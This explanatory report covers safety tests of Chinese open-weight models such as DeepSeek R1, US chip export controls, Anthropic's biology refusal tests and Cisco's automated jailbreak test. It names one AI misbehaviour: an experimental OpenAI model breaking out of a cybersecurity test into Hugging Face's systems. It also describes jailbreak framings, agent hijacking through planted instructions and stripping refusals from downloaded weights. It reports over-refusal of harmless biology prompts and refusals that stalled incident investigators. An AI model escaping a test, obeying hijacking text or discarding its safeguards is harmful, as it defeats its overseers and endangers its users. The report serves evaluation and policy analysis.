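# Safety Tests of Chinese Open AI Models in US Export-Control and Procurement Debates

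## What the tests measure and what they were used to argue for

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released a language model called R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and on tests of mathematics and programming it scored close to o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine a model's responses. This makes R1 an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. A week later Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost about 17 per cent of its market value in a day.

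The United States had restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022, largely to keep Chinese developers from getting this close. Some people in Washington concluded that the controls had failed. Others replied that the first controls had left a gap, because DeepSeek had worked with the H800, a chip that Nvidia modified for China after the first limits came in, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). US security agencies later offered another explanation for DeepSeek's progress. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek of harvesting the outputs of American models to train R1 and its sister model V3.

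Downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms rose nearly 1,000 per cent after January 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September. American companies and then the US government tested the models and reported that they failed on safety. Officials, legislators and AI developers have cited such results to argue for tighter limits on chip exports to China and for bans on Chinese models in government. Whether the results support either policy depends a good deal on which kind of failure the testers found.

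### Four kinds of safety failure

Headlines about "failed safety tests" run together four different findings:

- The model answers a harmful request put plainly. Developers train models to decline such requests, and a tester counts how often the refusal fails to appear.
- The model refuses the plain request but answers after a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusal. The prompt might wrap the request in a story, claim that the user is a doctor, or add a string of apparent nonsense.
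- The model acts against its own user. This can happen when it works as an agent, with software that lets it read files, browse and run commands. An attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email, the agent reads them, and it carries them out. The name for this is agent hijacking.
- The model can give accurate, useful help with serious harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. This is a dangerous capability, and it is separate from the model's willingness to answer.

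A model can fail one of these tests and pass the others. Suppose a society of magicians trains a chatbot never to explain a certain card trick. The chatbot refuses when asked directly how the trick works, but explains it when asked for a bedtime story in which a grandfather teaches the trick to a child. The chatbot also sorts the society's mail, and it ignores a hidden line in an email ordering it to send the membership list to a stranger. When somebody tries the method from the story, it doesn't work, because the chatbot never had a correct account of the trick. The chatbot has failed the jailbreak test and passed the others, and the secret is still safe. Another chatbot might refuse every disguised request even though its weights contain a complete and correct account of the trick.

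Testers usually report refusals, jailbreaks and hijackings as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attack attempts for which the model does what the attacker wants. In the best-known example from this debate, NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, against 8 per cent for American reference models. The rate depends on the requests, the jailbreak and the rule for what counts as compliance. It measures willingness to comply, so unless testers also check the answers, a model that returns nonsense about explosives can score as badly as one that returns a working recipe.

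Capability tests are quite different. In July 2026, the British and American government evaluators published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One benchmark in the assessment, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build a complete attack from a given software vulnerability. A high score is worrying, so a model can look safer on this measure simply by being worse at building attacks.

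Biology is harder to test because evaluators can't let users make the pathogen. Instead, they try to estimate uplift, which is how much more people can do with the model than with other resources they already have, such as a search engine. The method is still unsettled. NIST released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* for public comment on 24 November 2026, nearly two years after R1's release.

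A refusal is not always the safer outcome. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The investigators then used a Chinese open-weight model, as Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

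### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples and rewarding it for declining. This training is a model-level safeguard, and its effects are stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. A system-level safeguard is one the operator runs around the model, such as a filter that blocks some prompts, a filter on the answers, or a monitor that flags suspicious accounts. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can use both kinds, and it can adjust its filters quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak.

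Someone who downloads only the weights gets only the model-level safeguard, and can remove it. People usually do this by training the model a little further on examples that fully answer harmful requests. Because refusal is learned, this training can undo it while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact. People can also edit the weights directly to suppress the internal activity that precedes a refusal. The developer cannot prevent either method, or recall or patch the copy afterwards, because the copy is on someone else's computer.

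Removing an open-weight model's refusals costs little. In a November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the Republican chairmen of two House committees put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing for the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. The chairmen are arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, but the weakness they describe applies equally to American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the reference models in the government's DeepSeek evaluation. Strong refusals in an open-weight model will stop a casual user but do much less to stop someone with a modest budget and a reason to remove them.

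Safeguards outside the model complicate comparisons. If a tester sends prompts to an American model through its maker's commercial service, with filters running, and sends the same prompts to DeepSeek's weights on a server without filters, the gap between their scores reflects differences in both training and filtering. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model". Hugging Face distributes open models, so it has an interest in drawing attention away from the weights, but the point about measurement is still correct.

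### Three ways to use a Chinese model

"Using DeepSeek" can mean using DeepSeek's own app, paying an American cloud company that runs the model on its own servers, or running the model on one's own hardware.

| Way of using the model | Who receives the user's prompts | Who can run system-level safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's app or programming interface | The developer, on servers in China | The developer |
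| An American host | The host | The host and its customer |
| One's own machine | Nobody else, unless the user connects it to other services | The user |

The risk that Chinese authorities could obtain a user's data comes mainly from using the app or the developer's interface. When R1 was released, DeepSeek's privacy policy provided for storing user data in China, where the state can compel companies to hand it over. Running the same weights on a server in the United States removes that exposure.

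Hosting a model in the United States does not remove anything that training put into the weights. A model that is vulnerable to jailbreaks or hijacking remains so unless the host adds protection. The same applies to political slant and to any backdoor a developer may have planted, meaning hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. Safeguard removal is mainly a concern when people run the weights themselves, although customers can also remove safeguards if a host lets them retrain models.

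Users may not know which case applies to them. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. In a joint investigation, the committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

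The risks also differ in whom they affect. Data exposure and hijacking hurt whoever uses the model, while jailbreaks, safeguard removal and dangerous capability mostly hurt other people. The House chairmen describe breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A rule about which models the banks could use would not have applied to the attacker.

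### Bans on government use

A government-use ban forbids public employees or agencies from installing, buying or running particular products. Depending on its wording, it may cover only DeepSeek's app on official phones, or it may cover any model from a Chinese developer, including weights on an American server, and possibly extend to contractors. Several governments have adopted bans, and members of Congress have proposed wider ones. None of these measures removes the model weights from the internet or applies to a private company that does no government work.

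The findings on data exposure and hijacking are the most relevant to this policy, since an agency needs to know whether its assistant will leak files or follow instructions in a stranger's email. Jailbreak scores matter less because few federal employees will try to get dangerous information, such as an explanation of nerve agents, from an office assistant.

### Chip controls from 2022 to late 2026

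Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, so that Chinese companies have less computing power for training models and serving them to customers. They cannot affect model weights already public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls, and it has changed direction more than once.

- October 2022: BIS issued the first sweeping rule on 7 October, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recalls. It covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for China, in which it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.
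- October 2023: BIS began to count a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia then designed the H20, a reduced version of the H100.
- December 2024: BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and put 140 more Chinese entities on its list of restricted buyers.
- January 2025: Five days before R1 came out, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
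- Spring and summer 2025: BIS required a licence for H20 sales to China. In August it approved sales of the H20 and of a comparable AMD chip, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service.
- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump announced on 8 December that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with 25 per cent going to the United States, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) sets out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January. BIS had presumed that it would deny such licences; now it would judge them case by case. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an independent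 American laboratory must test the chips first.
- November 2026: A rule in force since 19 November tackles remote access, meaning Chinese companies' use of chips that sit in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

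The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). At Nvidia's published speed for the H200, that is roughly 760 chips. So in late 2026 a Chinese company can lawfully receive H200s in China if BIS grants a licence, while a foreign data centre also needs permission to rent that company more than a fairly small cluster. Beijing has called the controls "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), which cites the Associated Press.

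BIS justifies the November rule by what advanced models could do for a foreign military or intelligence service, citing risks such as weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. These concerns are about capability, so anyone who cites a jailbreak score to support chip controls needs a further premise, such as that more chips would let developers with poor safeguards build more dangerous models.

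### The government's evaluator

Most of the official test results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and remit on 3 June 2025 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). The following month, the administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them.

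The unit was renamed again after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, and by November 2026 CAISI had become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties as testing for demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, comparing American systems with those of "adversary" countries, tracking the adoption of foreign systems and looking for backdoors in them. The unit also works to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and to help secure US dominance of international standards. Its results can also inform federal purchasing. NIST notes that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's buying agency, to support evaluation during procurement.

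CAISI is a technical laboratory, but it has a stake in how American products compare with foreign ones and is part of the department that also runs the chip controls. Its choice of reference models and test conditions therefore deserves a close look, though this isn't evidence that its measurements are wrong. When the DeepSeek evaluation appeared in September 2025, Lutnick immediately said that it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". By then, American companies with their own commercial interests had been publishing results on R1 for eight months.

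## Anthropic's bioweapons test of DeepSeek R1

One of those companies was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with DeepSeek. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, host Jordan Schneider asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei replied that its engineers seemed talented and should take the risks of AI seriously. He said Anthropic had run its national-security tests on DeepSeek's models to see whether they could produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in a textbook. DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", Amodei said, because there were "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" to stop it from answering.

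He immediately added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way." He thought they might become dangerous later that year or the next.

Amodei described a test of whether the model could produce hard-to-find information, but the result he gave, that nothing stopped it from answering, is about willingness rather than ability. "Worst" is therefore a ranking on refusals, and his caveat suggests that he did not think the answers from DeepSeek's model would help an attacker much. News reports often conflated his claim with jailbreak results from a different test, which Cisco published at about the same time.

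### What Anthropic disclosed

On the podcast, Amodei didn't say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, how many questions it had asked, what the scores were, which other models it had compared, or whether anyone had checked the answers for accuracy. Anthropic gave some of these details over the next seven months.

On 6 March, Anthropic sent a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for the administration's AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) identified the model as R1 and wrote that it had answered "most" questions about biological weaponization, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. "Most" is weaker than "absolutely no blocks", since it implies that R1 sometimes refused. Anthropic also wrote that DeepSeek showed no direct capabilities relevant to national security. In the same part of the submission, it reported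 "concerning improvements" in the ability of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet to support aspects of bioweapons development.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave actual figures in June, when he testified before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. By then DeepSeek had released an update, R1-0528, and Anthropic had tested both versions. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, Clark (2025) reported that R1-0528 refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization, all of which experts had rated as concerning, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

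| | Amodei on ChinaTalk, February 2025 | Anthropic to the White House, March 2025 | Clark to the House, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model | Version not given | R1 | R1 and R1-0528 |
| Number of questions | Not given | Not given | 24, for R1-0528 |
| Result | "Absolutely no blocks" | Answered "most" questions | R1-0528 refused 4 |
| Comparison | "Basically any model" Anthropic had tested | None | Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12 |
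| Accuracy of the answers | Not given | Not given | Not given for the 24 questions; separate capability scores |

Anthropic's newest models therefore answered about half of the questions. At least one committee member, Representative Haley Stevens, seems to have missed this. She wrote in a follow-up question that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". In his reply in *Questions for the Record*, submitted on 10 September, Clark (2025) repeated the counts of 13 and 12 but did not point out that they contradict her statement.

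A gap of eight or nine questions is probably too large to be chance. But with only 24 questions, each answer moves the percentage by about four points, and Clark didn't say how many times Anthropic had asked each one. He compared the results with an "expected 50% refusal threshold" that the two Claude models only just met, and he didn't explain where the threshold came from. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protections against bioweapons misuse, but Clark didn't say whether Claude's filters were running during the test. If they were, the test compared R1-0528's training with Claude's training plus filters.

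Clark gave no count for the original R1, presumably the model Amodei had in mind. He said only that the R1 models rarely refused.

### Refusal rates in a larger test

Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, have since measured refusals on a much bigger set of questions. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 398 risky biology prompts to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. Three other AI models judged whether each reply contained the substance of what the prompt asked for. R1 was not tested, but later DeepSeek models were. DeepSeek-V3.1 came last, with correct refusals on 5.6 per cent of the prompts, and the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was below 30 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 96.4 per cent.

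This fits what Anthropic said about DeepSeek. It also shows how many American models of R1's period had weak refusals in biology:

- Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused roughly 9 to 12 per cent of the prompts.
- OpenAI's GPT-4 generation refused roughly 11 to 26 per cent.
- Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, refused 28.1 per cent.

On this evidence, R1 could have been the worst model Anthropic had ever tested and still have been only modestly worse than several American products. Amodei did not say how large the gap was.

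The BioTIER results also show a drawback of strict refusal. Marshall and her co-authors added 144 harmless prompts, some close to sensitive topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent of these, whereas most models answered more than 98 per cent. A developer might accept a lower refusal rate to avoid turning away students and working biologists, but that hardly justifies a rate as low as 5.6 per cent.

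Filters can change such scores quickly. Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro a few weeks after the first run and found that its refusal rate had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent. Almost all of the refusals in the retest came from a filter on Google's service, which had produced none in the first run.

### How capable R1 was in biology

R1 could help someone build a weapon only if its answers were correct, and Anthropic's private tests suggest that they often weren't. Clark reported that R1 scored about 17 out of 100 and R1-0528 scored 22 on a set of tasks about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, compared with about 50 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and over 80 for Claude Sonnet 4. On most of Anthropic's other biodefence tests, R1-0528 did no better than the company's model from October 2024. The DeepSeek model was more willing to answer than the latest Claude models but much less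 able on most of these tasks.

Clark mentioned one exception. On the hardest questions in one test of biological weaponization, both Claude and R1 beat human experts, and R1 beat the most recent Claude models. He didn't give the number of questions or the size of R1's lead. The scoring of refusals may partly explain that lead. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) counted a refusal as zero in one of its tests, and if Anthropic did the same, Claude would have lost marks for any question it declined. This is only a guess, because Clark doesn't give the scoring rule.

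A separate published score makes R1 look stronger. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, written by researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and two universities. A respondent has to pick out every true statement from a list, which helps explain why even specialists score low. eWeek reported these results:

| Model or group | Score (per cent) |
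|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 38.6 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 37.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6 |
| Expert virologists with internet access | 22.1 |

On this test, R1 was close to the best American models of spring 2025 and ahead of an Anthropic model only three months older. It also beat virologists answering questions in their own specialities. But the test includes questions with images, and R1 handles only text. eWeek doesn't explain how the researchers dealt with this, so differences of a few points between R1 and the other models may not mean much.

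These scores seem inconsistent with Anthropic's 17 out of 100. Clark noted that some public tests had made R1-0528 look close to the frontier, and he argued for keeping tests private so that developers can't train on them. Training on public tests can't fully explain R1's virology score, because that test's answers weren't public either. A more likely explanation is that the two tests measure different skills. The virology questions test whether someone can diagnose what went wrong in an experiment, whereas Anthropic's tasks covered design and acquisition. R1 may have been good at troubleshooting but poor at those tasks.

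### From answers to working weapons

Even a correct answer may not help a novice much. In June 2025, the AI research group Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of eight AI developers' biological tests. Ho and Berg found that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is hard to interpret. Written tests don't measure the hands-on skill that people acquire only by doing experiments, or the difficulty of getting a well-equipped laboratory without anyone noticing. Ho and Berg thought sceptics sometimes overstate these obstacles. They concluded that the existing tests didn't provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, though they didn't rule it out.

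A refusal test like the one Anthropic reported for R1 measures only whether the model replies. An uplift trial, which compares novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet, comes closer to measuring whether the model would help someone acquire a bioweapon. Anthropic has done this on a small scale with Claude. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and one group used a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic reported no such trial with R1 in its statements about the model.

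The largest public trial in a real laboratory ran in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off.

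In the AI group, 5.2 per cent finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, though the AI users tended to get further through the individual steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong's team estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

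Tests done on a computer have given very different results. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours, and found that those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models available included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

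That last finding weakens the contrast between R1 and American models in 2025, since a determined user could get a lot from either. Participants in the laboratory trial used American models with the filters off, and fewer than one in ten finished, which suggests that something other than refusals held most novices back. R1 wasn't in the trial, but it was a weaker biology assistant than the models that were, according to Anthropic's scores. These results cannot establish how useful the much stronger models of late 2026 would be.

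Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about R1. In his September answers, Clark wrote that neither R1 nor its update had capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks".

In May 2025, Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, published *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025). He accepted that R1 had few guardrails and was not yet highly capable in biology, but asked what would happen when someone published the weights of a model that was as capable as Claude Opus 4 and refused as little as R1. Anthropic had just announced that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4, its own model, would significantly help people with basic technical training to make bioweapons. Opus 4 was the first model to raise this concern at Anthropic, and the announcement came three months after Amodei had predicted that models might become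 dangerous within a year or two.

For Adler's scenario, R1's low refusal rate matters mainly as evidence of how DeepSeek might treat a stronger model. Even if a model refused reliably, his problem would remain mostly unsolved, because users can remove the refusal behavior from downloaded weights.

### Anthropic's interests and its own record

Anthropic gains if customers and officials distrust DeepSeek. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei called DeepSeek a new competitor and called for a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Anthropic made the same request in its White House submission. In December 2025, its head of national security testified to a Senate subcommittee about competition with China and described Anthropic as the fourth most valuable private company in the world (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Adler, who took the R1 result seriously,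 also noted that Anthropic had an incentive to report it.

Ho and Berg point out that AI companies have reason to underreport dangerous capabilities in their own models, because a bad result means delays and extra precautions. A company has the opposite incentive when it tests a rival's model.

Yet much of the evidence that makes R1 look less alarming comes from Anthropic. The company published R1's low capability scores, disclosed that its own models answered about half of the 24 questions, and admitted that R1 had beaten Claude on one set of hard questions. A company interested only in discrediting a competitor would have left these results out. Anthropic was less careful in its summaries. Clark told the committee in his opening statement that DeepSeek's systems "exhibit the same risks" as Anthropic's, without the safeguards, but in the addendum he reported a score of 22 for R1-0528 and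 over 80 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's own record on biological safety is better than most, but it has some lapses. Ho and Berg found that it reported ten biological-risk tests for Claude Opus 4, compared with four from OpenAI for o3 and o4-mini. They found no information from DeepSeek about whether it had run any. Adler praised the extra protections on Opus 4 but thought Anthropic might not have pushed its models hard enough when looking for dangerous abilities. He also criticised the company for apparently loosening a security commitment shortly before having to meet it.

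Later Claude models have had problems too. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). That September the company announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support bioweapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) noted that there were five such cases and that no law had required Anthropic to act. The episode shows that people seek this kind of help even from a model with strong refusals. Because Anthropic hosts Claude, it could see the activity and cut it off, which DeepSeek can't do when someone runs R1 on their own machine.

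### How much secrecy the test needed

Testers have good reasons to keep some details of a bioweapons test private. An attacker could learn what to look for from a list of questions that experts consider especially concerning, and a set of model answers would help even more. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which is the reason Clark stressed to Congress.

Neither reason explains everything Anthropic left out. Ho and Berg argue that developers often withhold facts that wouldn't help an attacker. In one Claude trial, for example, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement over people using only the internet as a sign of significant additional risk. The internet-only baseline was 25 per cent, so the threshold appeared to be 125 per cent, but Anthropic hadn't stated the maximum score. Without such basic information, outsiders mostly have to take a company's word for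 its results.

SecureBio's researchers found a workable compromise with BioTIER. They concealed the name of a topic on which nearly every model failed, but published the number of prompts and runs, the scoring method and each model's results. Government evaluators can also check a company's findings without making the questions public, and CAISI has since tested GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model, on biology questions. Clark told Congress that Anthropic's national-security expertise was limited compared with the federal government's, and he asked for government tests that people would broadly accept as legitimate.

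Anthropic revealed nothing dangerous by disclosing that R1-0528 refused 4 of 24 questions. If it had published a similar count for the original R1 when Amodei made his claim, listeners could have judged what "the worst" meant.

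## Cisco's jailbreak test of DeepSeek R1

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Cisco, an American company that makes networking equipment and sells security software, published a jailbreak test of the model. Researchers from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before, ran the test with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. They took 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and used software to search for a version of each one that R1 would answer, which it found for all 50.

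Cisco published a score and took its requests from a public collection, whereas Amodei gave no figures on ChinaTalk. Cisco also tested five American models. R1 did worst, but two of the American models did nearly as badly.

### The requests in HarmBench

Before HarmBench, researchers who invented jailbreaks mostly tested them on their own lists of requests with their own scoring rules, so nobody could tell which attack or which model was stronger. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, proposed a common standard. They summarised the usage policies of four AI companies and wrote 510 requests that a public chatbot ought to refuse. Of these, 110 involve images. Cisco drew on the other 400, which are text only. HarmBench has seven categories:

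- cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion
- chemical and biological weapons, and drugs
- copyright violations
- misinformation and disinformation
- harassment and bullying
- illegal activities
- general harm

Every request counts equally, so writing a cruel message counts against a model as much as helping with a chemical weapon. Cisco wrote that its sample covered six categories but didn't name the missing one. It may have been copyright, but only if the team deliberately left those requests out. They make up a quarter of the text requests, so a random draw of 50 would almost certainly have included some.

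Under HarmBench's rules, a model fails if it clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if it does it badly. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, a model asked for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, fails even if the code it writes doesn't work. They chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its competence, so R1's score measures only how often it tried to comply.

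Some of the answers would also have been easy to find elsewhere. One of HarmBench's authors searched Google for answers to 20 requests from an older collection, AdvBench, and found half of them. Half of HarmBench's text requests are similar to those in such older collections. Another quarter include specific background, such as a profile of the person to be deceived, and the same author found no answers for a sample of 20 of these.

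### How the attack worked

In an automated jailbreak, software rewrites a request, sends it to the model, checks whether the model refused, and if so tries again with a different wording. Cisco said little about its version except that it went further than a method the team had published the year before.

Cisco defined the attack success rate as the share of requests for which the search found a jailbreak. A persistent search can make different models look alike on this measure. If each rewording has a one-in-five chance of getting past a model, an attacker with 20 independent tries gets through about 99 per cent of the time, because 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99. If each rewording has an even chance against a second model, the attacker gets through almost every time, so the two models score about the same. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent. Cisco didn't say how many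 tries it allowed, so R1's score doesn't show how many the software needed.

R1 did have some refusal training. Stanford's HELM project gives models the HarmBench requests directly, with no jailbreak, and grades the replies with its own classifier, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* explains. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports that R1 scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 is safest. That is a poor score, but a model with no safeguards would have scored close to zero.

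The team set the models' temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, to 0. At that setting a model always picks the most likely next word, which makes results easier to reproduce. Ordinary users usually get some randomness, so a model might refuse them a prompt it answered in Cisco's test, or answer one it refused.

Software checked the replies for refusals, and people then verified the jailbreaks, though Cisco didn't say how many replies they read. It also didn't say how it accessed each model, so OpenAI's filters could account for part of the gap between o1-preview's and R1's results.

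The assessment cost less than $50. If that covers all six models, the team spent less than 17 cents on each search. Cisco presented the low cost as a strength of its method, but it also means an attacker with very little money could do the same.

### What 50 requests can show

Cisco charted the six models' rates as percentages. The table converts each percentage back into a number of requests and adds a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true rates consistent with the result.

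| Model | Developer | Successful attacks out of 50 | Attack success rate (per cent) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100 | 93 to 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96 | 86 to 99.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86 | 73 to 94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64 | 49 to 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36 | 23 to 51 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26 | 15 to 40 |

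The Gemini figure comes from HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing*, which is not a very reliable source. It gives Claude's rate as 26 per cent, but Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36 per cent. The lower end of the range in SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* is also 36 per cent, so Claude's rate is almost certainly 36 per cent.

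The table includes intervals because another random draw of 50 requests would have produced somewhat different scores. A common approximation for the margin on either side of a rate p, measured on n requests, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives about 12 percentage points for o1-preview but zero for R1, which would mean that 50 requests had established R1's true rate with certainty, so the table uses an exact method instead. For R1, the lower limit is the true rate at which 50 successes out of 50 would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. Solving p⁵⁰ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.93.

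R1 clearly did worse than o1-preview, Claude and Gemini, but the test can't show whether it is weaker than Llama. The two differed by only two requests, which Llama resisted and R1 didn't. If the models were equally weak and faced the same 50 requests, R1 would have been as likely as Llama to be the one that resisted each of those two. The same model would resist both half the time by chance, just as two coin tosses match half the time.

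R1 and GPT-4o differed on seven requests, all in GPT-4o's favor. If the two models were equally resistant to jailbreaks, seven differences would all favor the same model only about once in 64 tries, the same odds as seven coin tosses all matching. R1 was therefore probably weaker than GPT-4o, but the test measures the gap poorly.

These intervals account only for chance in the selection of prompts, not for the choice of jailbreak, the number of attempts or the scoring rule. Mazeika and colleagues found that with an older scoring method, changing only the limit on the model's output length shifted attack success rates by up to 30 percentage points. Cisco's researchers have since used much larger samples. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested each model with 2,006 prompts, which reduced the margin of error for single prompts to about two percentage points. They warned readers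 against making much of small differences.

Other evidence from the same week suggests that R1 was easier to jailbreak than ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that Kela, a firm that tracks cybercrime, called R1 "significantly more vulnerable". Kela had used the "Evil Jailbreak", a prompt that tells the model to play a character with no rules. According to SecurityWeek, several firms got past R1's safeguards with old methods that other developers had already dealt with. Old jailbreaks may show this difference better than a persistent search, because the search also succeeded against GPT-4o most of the time.

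#### The chemical and biological requests

Cisco also broke the results down by category. R1 reportedly did as badly on the chemical and biological requests as two American models, Llama and GPT-4o, so the test does not appear to show that R1 was uniquely dangerous in biology.

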